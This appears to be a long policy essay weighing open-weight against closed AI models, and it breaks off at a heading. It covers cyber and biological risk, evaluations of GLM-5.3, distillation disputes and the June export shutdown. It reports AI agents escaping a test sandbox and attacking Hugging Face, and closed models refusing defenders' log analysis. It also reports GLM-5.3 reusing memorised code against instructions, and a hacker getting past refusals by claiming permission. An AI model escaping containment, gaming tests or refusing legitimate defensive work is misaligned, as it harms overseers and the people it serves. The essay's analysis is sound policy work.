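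If open models lag in virology by four to ten months, as they do in other areas, an open model should match GPT-5.5's virology score between August 2026 and February 2027. This is only a rough guess, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. For now, the evidence that open models add to the danger is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

### What it costs to run a dangerous model

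Lambert argues that most people who download a very large model couldn't use it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he estimates that a model on the scale of Mythos Preview might need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. It would also need good software around it. He therefore expects an open equivalent to make the best attackers more powerful without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He stresses that these are guesses, since Anthropic hasn't published the model's size.

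The open models AISI tested cost less to run than the closed ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but a full run with V4-Pro would still cost less than $6 even if the largest increase applied to the whole bill.

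Those prices are for a model on somebody else's servers, where the host might notice an attack and ban the customer. Lambert's argument is stronger for attackers who want privacy and must rent or buy their own machines. But these attackers may not need the machines for long. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing. Many ordinary criminals could pay that, and a gang that collects ransoms could afford several days at $10,000.

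Lambert is right that running a large model also takes skill. In Mozilla's survey, 23 percent of developers named the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling open models as an obstacle. But some of that difficulty comes from serving many customers reliably, which an attacker working alone doesn't have to do.

Smaller models lower both barriers. According to Mozilla, the best open model that runs on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on an index of general ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. That finding is about general ability, and long attacks may require larger models for some time. But if hacking follows the same pattern, high running costs will only delay access for people with little money.

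Lambert expects open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in coding, because developers can train them on so much public code, and he thinks most hacking ability may come from being very good at coding. He doesn't claim that cost makes every release safe, and he accepts that misuse for hacking might make it "morally grey" to publish models above some level of ability.

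## Whether open access helps attackers or defenders more

An open model that makes attackers stronger can still leave people safer, because defenders can download it too. Researchers call the comparison between the two effects the offence-defence balance. The companies that signed the open letter expect broad access to favour defenders, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. CSET (2025) says that one of its reports on the question, which covers only cybersecurity, found many answers rather than one.

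### What decides the balance

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use. The maintainers write a patch, and each organisation then has to install it. A good model can speed up finding the flaw and writing the patch. It helps much less with installation, because a hospital, for example, may have nobody free to test the update or may be unable to switch off the affected machine.

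Attackers benefit when organisations are slow to install a patch, since the published patch shows them where the flaw was. If half of the organisations still exposed install the patch every ten days, an attacker who needs 30 days to turn it into a working attack will find one organisation in eight still exposed. If a model cuts the 30 days to one, 93 percent will still be exposed. Writing the patch a week sooner wouldn't change either figure, because organisations and attackers can both start only when the patch comes out.

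In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. Uren thinks the same worry prompted the Five Eyes agencies' June warning about the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks. The shrinking lag between closed and open models adds to this worry. The UK AI Security Institute warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

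Owners of some machines hardly ever patch them. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, an industry source argues that cheap open models will do the most damage to industrial control systems, old security cameras and the systems that run heating and door locks. Companies often don't know they have these devices, let alone what software is on them. INL, a US national laboratory, calls the contest between digital attack and defence a "treadmill" that AI has sped up, and thinks defenders may be near the limit of what digital defence can achieve. Some protection has to come from outside the software, such as a mechanical stop that prevents a hacker from pushing a pump too far.

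The number of attackers matters too. A skilled hacker's time used to be scarce, so small targets were often not worth attacking. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a criminal economy in which no single task is the bottleneck, but private AI could help with many tasks at once. One person could manage a team of hacking agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread. A small target such as a town library might then be worth attacking, because it would take a few dollars of computing instead of a week of a hacker's time.

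Defenders have a large advantage in software because a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. They can also search their own code for flaws before publishing it, when attackers can't yet see it. If models found most of a program's serious flaws, and maintainers didn't add new ones just as fast, later attackers would have fewer to find.

The effects described above come from capable models, whether open or closed. Publishing a model's weights matters only to people who couldn't already use an equally good closed model. Large software companies had Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 came out, so among defenders an open release mostly helps small companies, volunteers and organisations outside the selected groups. Among attackers, it mostly helps those whom developers of closed models would have refused or banned. Whether openness helps defence therefore depends more on whether small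 defenders can use a model as quickly as criminals can than on how many flaws it can find.

Restricting access to a model, even perfectly, would leave vulnerable computers, such as a library's, unpatched. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing weak infrastructure. Governments could in principle do both, and delaying an attacker is more useful if someone makes repairs in the meantime.

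### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as "an open shield" for an open world, according to Axios. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe the launch as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos. Z.ai argued that strong defensive tools should go to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to a few companies with closed models.

As its main evidence, Z.ai said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). They were in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, among other places, and some were about 40 years old. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, which would be considerably more alarming.

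After a model finds possible flaws, someone has to check them. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the company Noze, cites an example from the paper behind CyberGym, one of the security tests on which Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's score. The researchers checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine new flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings could easily get more reports from strangers with a model than she can read. Z.ai has offered to scan maintainers' code for them, which helps find flaws but may add to the reports they have to check.

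Z.ai also published its count of 2,436 flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights. The count is good evidence that capable models can help defenders, but a closed developer could have found the flaws in the same way and reported them to the same maintainers. To support open release in particular, Z.ai would need to show which flaws other people found and fixed once they had the model.

### What outside testers found

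CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the hosting company Donweb, CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier.

Anthropic followed with its own tests on 29 September. The main one, ExploitBench, uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic also set 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 never succeeded. GLM-5.3 was thus nearly as good as Mythos Preview at these tasks, and anyone could download it less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the company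 considered too dangerous for general release.

In another test, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of attention from an expert. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker, but an attacker could have done the same work and kept the flaws secret.

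The techniques that usually got Fasano and colleagues past GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed on Claude models with safeguards on. But the simulation didn't run any code, as Donweb's article points out, so it measured how often GLM-5.3 would cooperate with an attacker, not how often the attack would have worked.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reached its result by a less direct route. On 2 October it reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent, based on tests of GLM-5.2. It then tested GLM-5.3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, and the newer model scored just 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The testers looked through the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading. They changed three settings in the software connecting the models to the test and ran both GLM models again. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's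 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports the new scores, which the institute published on 30 October:

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks in which it reached the middle level or higher | Tasks in which it reached the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

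In seven of its eight best results, GLM-5.3 was able to run arbitrary code on the target, which Kimi K3 never did. The institute didn't rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's performance relative to Opus. Testers reported fairly similar scores for GLM-5.3, though. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points, and CAISI reported about 9.8 after counting the best of three attempts at each task.

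All 41 tasks would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices, or less than $17 each. That is cheap for a working attack, but the institute tested V8 by itself, without a real browser's other defences, such as the sandbox that contains the damage when one part fails. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even finished attacks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, found direct signs of such memorisation. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. A hospital's private software isn't in anyone's training data,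 so GLM-5.3 may be worse at finding flaws there, whether for the hospital or for a criminal. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

Irregular's other test relied less on memory. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 attacks on simulated networks, based on real incidents, in which each stage depended on the last. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

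The testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a serious hacking tool. But they mostly tested its use in attacks, and none measured how much faster a small company could fix its systems with the same model. Fasano and colleagues say defenders can benefit too, but don't estimate by how much.

### What happened after the weights came out

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert replied to the warnings in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the level of ability people associated with Mythos. But he finds little public evidence that anything has changed, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He concludes that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, the world would probably have been more or less fine. There would have been more incidents, and the threat would have grown somewhat faster,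 but it would not have jumped to a new level. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

People who had warned that a model like this would make attacks much easier should have expected some visible change, so Lambert's point about a quiet September is at least weak evidence against the most alarming versions of that claim. It isn't evidence against slower harm, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims can take months to notice a break-in. Lambert says that he has much to learn about how cybersecurity works and that the real answer will take years.

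He also notes that most publicly reported AI-aided attacks used closed models. One reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the attackers they catch among their customers, while nobody can do the same for people who run GLM-5.3 on private machines. Even if criminals used open and closed models equally, most reported attacks would still involve closed models.

The agencies' November reports at first seemed to support Lambert. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual review at the start of the month. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, tricked someone with a phishing message, used a real account, or entered through a remote-access service. In recent state-backed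 attacks, the attackers mostly exploited known flaws and didn't rely on AI that could carry out an attack by itself.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

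Lambert's remark that little had changed is therefore out of date. His guess that there would be more incidents but no leap still fits the NCSC's observations quite well. His other claim, that the world would be more or less fine, depends on how much damage these campaigns do, which is unclear from the two warnings.

### What can be blamed on open models

The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests the release may have contributed, but the timing fits other explanations equally well. Over the same months, closed models improved, tools for running agents got better, and people were reselling access to closed models. The NCSC attributes the rise partly to open models but does not say how much they contributed.

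Some cases point to open models more directly. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞. Attackers can't do that with a closed model unless its weights have leaked. Hijacking the systems also makes the victim pay for the computing a large model needs. The August attack on Taiwan's government is weaker evidence because Dream reported it before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and open-source agent software can work with a closed model.

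To blame an attack on open release, investigators would need to know which model the attacker used, which usually means seizing a machine or getting records from a hosting company. They would also need some reason to think the attacker couldn't have done the same with a closed model, a resold account or ordinary hacking tools. Public reports rarely contain either. The evidence supports the claims that attackers use open models and that AI has made attacks more frequent, but it isn't yet enough to estimate how many attacks would have failed if every developer had kept its weights private.

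By the same standard, a flaw that a defender fixed with GLM-5.3 counts in favour of openness only if the defender couldn't have used a closed model instead. Supporters of open release have one well-documented case of this.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents began their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that used two methods to make the company's data-processing system run code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They then gave themselves greater privileges and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. The agents had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had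 deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation.

Hugging Face had to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, far too many for a few people to read quickly, so it made sense to use a model. It switched to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help. Those refusals were meant to stop hackers, but a record of an attack contains much the same material as the preparations for one.

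Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure their software. The attacking agents had weakened safeguards, while the defenders faced the full ones. An ordinary criminal couldn't have obtained OpenAI's unreleased model, but one who removed the refusals from an open model would have the same advantage over a defender who relied on closed models.

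Closed developers could respond by verifying professional investigators in advance and relaxing refusals for them, as OpenAI has begun to do for some defenders. This would help companies that apply before they need access. It would help less if a company hasn't applied by the time it discovers a break-in, or can't legally send its logs to an outside supplier.

Still, Hugging Face only needed a model that could read logs, explain malicious code and run privately. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this, although it was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. Defenders clearly benefit from having some capable open model that does not refuse too often. Whether they also need every later, more dangerous model depends on how often they must build an attack themselves to confirm that a flaw is real.

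### Why biology may be different

Amodei's strongest objection to the open letter concerns biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and production of COVID-19 vaccines.

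One argument that open access favors attackers compares the slowest step on each side. If AI removes most of the attacker's delay, but defenders still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate people, giving both sides the same model increases the attacker's advantage. Defenders vastly outnumber attackers, but this doesn't help much because more scientists with better models would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish. One successful attack might also be enough, since a virus can spread without further work by the person who released it.

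One objection is that Amodei's example favors defenders more than he suggests. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American hospitals gave the first vaccine doses outside trials that December. Vaccinating most of the population took well into 2021, so "multi-year" is a fair description of the whole task, but the first protection came sooner. AI might shorten vaccine design further, but design was already the quick part, and a pandemic can kill a great many people in eleven months.

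A better objection is that defence can begin before an attack. Governments can stockpile protective masks, clean the air in public buildings, monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses, and require companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. None of these measures requires knowing which virus will come. But they take years to put in place, which is at least as good a reason to delay releasing a dangerous model as it is to publish one.

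Attackers also have slow steps. They must obtain materials, keep a virus alive, and find out whether what they have made works, all without being caught or infecting themselves. Alexander observes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at bioterrorism. These steps are the main uncertainty in Amodei's argument. He describes what sufficiently capable models "may" be able to do, but doesn't show that any existing model makes the laboratory work quick. The tests he wants before release could measure how much a model helps a novice, but not how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

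Even if open models turned out to help defenders in software, that would not show they do the same in biology. A maintainer can copy a patch to a million computers for almost nothing, whereas vaccinating a million people takes a million doses. In software, the model that finds a flaw can often also write the fix, and a test shows within minutes whether it worked. CSET similarly describes cybersecurity as an intrinsically digital field, with quick feedback between training a model and using it. A model that can explain how to grow a virus, however, does not thereby produce a treatment for it.

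It is just as easy to make this mistake in the other direction, by inferring biological risk from cyberattacks. GLM-5.3's skill at attacking browsers doesn't show how skilled it is with biological viruses, and a biological attack requires keeping organisms or viruses viable in a laboratory, which hacking does not. The NCSC's November warning is therefore not grounds for concluding that open models are about to cause a wave of biological attacks.

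The two fields also differ in how much people can learn from experience. Criminals attack computers every day, so agencies can see a rise in attacks within a few months and defenders can respond. Biological attacks are so rare that a quiet year after the release of an open model would be almost no evidence that the model was safe. Lambert judged GLM-5.3 by what happened after its release, which is reasonable for hacking but would be reckless for a model that could help start a pandemic.

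Keeping such a model closed might also harm defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost anyone who runs a computer needs protection from hackers, whereas the people who need a model's help with dangerous viruses are relatively few and mostly work at institutions that a developer could check. Refusals could still delay their work, as they delayed Hugging Face's. But a general-purpose model's weights contain information about both fields, so a developer that publishes them to help small companies fix their software also publishes whatever the weights contain about viruses.

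## Whether closed models are safely controlled, and who controls them

Keeping a model's weights private protects people only if the developer can control what happens to the model. Customers may get around its safeguards, banned users may buy access from someone else, outsiders may steal the weights, and a rival may copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Even if the developer prevents all of this, it has a great deal of power over everyone who depends on the model, and so does the government it answers to.

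### How well safeguards hold against misuse

In June 2026 the firm OALABS Research described a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He wasn't very skilled. He edited his résumé on the hijacked machine he was attacking from, which gave investigators his full name and location. According to Uren, he often gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the rest. When a model objected, he reworded the request and said he had permission to test the company's security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around all of them.

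Uren doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless. Professional security testers send the same requests with the same explanation, so a developer can't tell them from criminals without knowing more about who is asking. Uren also thinks the man could have done as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that people can run on their own machines.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic stopped these people from using Claude, but only after they had done serious damage.

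Newer safeguards seem stronger. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos, which have extra protections. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it notices.

The results in biology are mixed too. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work of a researcher outside the US who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, so the researcher could get help only from two weaker models. Anthropic judged that this help was mainly clerical. But someone else used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous.

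Anthropic concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological abilities is to vet the users. It doesn't treat these cases as evidence of an imminent attack. In a month of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

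Toner (2026), who studies AI policy, told senators in April that American companies had seen "mixed success" in preventing misuse and had to balance prevention against keeping their products easy to use. Vetting every user would stop more criminals but also turn away many of the small companies and independent researchers that supporters of openness worry about excluding.

### Resold and stolen access

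Vetting also works only if the person who passed the check is the one using the model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks that spread requests over so many fraudulent accounts that banning one makes little difference. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days. It had also built a system that automatically used another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

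Other people steal access from paying customers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the developer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Resold access is still much less useful to an attacker than a copy of the weights. The buyer faces the same refusals and filters as other customers, can't remove them by retraining the model, and has to find a new account after each ban. If Anthropic improves its filters, the changes apply to the resellers' customers right away.

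### Whether thieves can take the weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do everything that a user of an open model can, while most defenders would still have to ask the developer for access. In that respect, theft could be worse than publication. There is little public evidence about the risk of theft, partly because successful thieves have good reason to keep it secret. The 2023 LLaMA leak is a poor guide to this risk because Meta had already sent those weights to outside researchers.

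A model's file size doesn't offer much protection against theft. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than a terabyte of data from a single technology provider. State spies also target proprietary technology. The Russian group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

Developers' own security can also fail. Uren explains that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they hacked OpenAI's infrastructure to escape their test sandbox. This doesn't show that an outsider could reach the weights of a leading model, which a developer presumably guards more carefully than a test environment.

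Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies don't have Claude's weights. Anthropic found several of them using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as recently as July 2026, and a company with the weights could have run the model itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence agency might have stolen the weights without telling its country's companies.

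### How distillation works

To distil a model, a company sends a large set of tasks to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. The student learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, because it can imitate the steps as well as the result. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies doing it to someone else's model without permission.

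Distillation trains a student model on the collected answers of a teacher model, whose weights never leave the developer's servers. The student isn't an exact copy, and it doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either, since better reasoning helps with almost everything.

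Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement that distillation also weakens limits on chip sales, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

### The accusation against Alibaba

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled its models, according to Lawfare. The White House took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection.

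Anthropic made the largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June. According to Reuters, it blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day. It says Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

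Alibaba seems to have neither admitted nor denied this at the time, and it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Others rejected the charge. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and protect a monopoly. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying harvested conversations with Claude.

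In July China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry was responding to the claims about Moonshot, and it also called distillation widespread in both countries. Distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

On 8 September three American security agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The American government and companies have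 an interest in the dispute, but this many separate complaints make it hard to believe that nothing happened.

How far distillation improved the Chinese models is much less clear. Ball doubts that it explains K3's performance, and his view deserves some weight because he works for one of the companies that complained. Uren reports that Lambert also considers the effect overstated and expects distillation to matter less as training methods change. Anthropic, however, found that fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected were enough for significant gains. According to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14 percent. Distillation is one possible reason why Chinese models come so close to American ones with so much less computing power, and more efficient training is another.

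Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. If so, it sent some of its customers' data to a company they hadn't chosen, which did not happen to people who ran Kimi's published weights themselves. Some of the answers that impressed Kimi's users may also have come from Claude. Testers such as CAISI avoid this problem when they run downloaded weights themselves.

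### Why both sides cite distillation

People who want tighter control see distillation as a leak that developers and governments can reduce. Their best example is Z.ai's attempt to extract hacking abilities from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic has since made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, and it can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. The law could also do more, since existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

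Critics of tight control can draw the opposite lesson from the same example. After Z.ai gave up on Fable, it turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. It then published GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at some kinds of attack. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The Stimson Center expects access restrictions to work only in the very short term, because open and closed rivals catch up quickly.

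The example supports part of each argument. A careful developer can protect its own model, but it can't stop a competitor from distilling a less careful developer's model. Shared standards for closed developers would therefore achieve more than one company's precautions. They might still not stop open models from catching up, particularly if Lambert is right that those models depend less and less on distillation.

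### Where the 88 percent figure comes from

People who fear concentrated power are partly worried about closed developers whose controls work well. Supporters of openness often point out that there are few such companies. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the open letter.

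The number is an estimate from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. That investment could bias the estimate of each company's share more than the estimate of the three companies' combined share, but it could affect both.

It also measures something narrower than control of AI, because it covers only American enterprises and only the models they reach through an API in working products. A company that runs an open model on its own computers, the alternative Kostanyan recommends, may not be counted at all. The estimate is older than K3 and GLM-5.3. Mozilla's more recent figures suggest that closed companies dominate spending much more than use.

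Three large suppliers can still compete, so a customer who dislikes one company's prices or rules can switch to another. But the leading closed developers are all American, and switching between them doesn't protect anyone from the American government.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards that passed risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice when this happened, unless the request looked like distillation. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers were shocked that Anthropic would secretly give them a weaker model. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

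The next day Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, warned White House officials that it knew of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company shut off both models for everyone late that Friday evening.

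Americans lost access because the order restricted access by nationality as well as location. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic would have had to determine every user's nationality to comply without a complete shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

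The shutdown lasted nearly three weeks. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

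Because the dangerous model was closed, its developer could withdraw it after somebody found a weakness, repair it, and make it available to the public again. Nobody could have done that with GLM-5.3. The order covered only two models, so customers could go back to Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

The June order is also an example of what supporters of openness fear. Every user lost both models in one evening, and none of them had any say in it. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, recorded during an earlier clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War, Ball said officials abroad already feared that an American president might quarrel with a country such as Brazil and switch off public services that relied on American models. The June order wasn't aimed at any one country, but it showed that Washington could cut off foreign users of a closed model without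 warning.

The earlier clash over military use of Claude also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Stimson Center worries that officials could use safety powers to punish a company they dislike. Even if safety was the government's only reason in June, customers had no good way to check. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese models.

### How far open weights spread power

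Anyone who was running DeepSeek V4-Pro on their own machines in June could carry on as before. Ball calls open weights "the insurance policy" against governments that want too much control over AI, but they protect only people who can run a good enough model. Talking to Ball, Lambert guessed that a very large open model might need $100,000 of computing a day, along with expertise and good supporting software. That is ten times his estimate for a model on the scale of Mythos Preview, so these numbers are very rough. A government or a large bank could afford either amount, but most organisations could not.

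Building the next model takes far more money. Lambert works at Ai2, an American research institute with a budget of around $100 million, and says its models are falling behind the frontier. He doubts that any company will give models away to sell its other products once AI costs closer to a trillion dollars. Ball suggests that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could pay for a shared open model, but he expects it to be worse than a private company's.

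For now, Chinese companies build most of the leading open models. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one user can download a model many times, but Alibaba's lead is very large. A country that replaces Claude with Alibaba's Qwen no longer has to worry that the US government will shut off its model, but the Chinese government could still cut off new versions.

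Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. If Chinese developers need to do this with Claude and GPT to keep up, open models partly depend on the companies they are supposed to protect people from, and better safeguards on closed models would slow those developers down. If Ball and Lambert are right that distillation explains little of the developers' progress, open models are more independent of those companies, and tighter control of American models will do less to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

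## Why each side thinks its own concern weighs more

Two people can agree about how well GLM-5.3 builds attacks, how easily users can remove its refusals and how much money it saves small companies, and still disagree about whether Z.ai should have published it. One thinks mainly of the people already using the model, whose benefits are easy to see and spread widely, though each person may gain only a little. The other thinks of an attack that will probably never happen, but that could kill many people and that nobody could undo.

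### A catastrophe on each side

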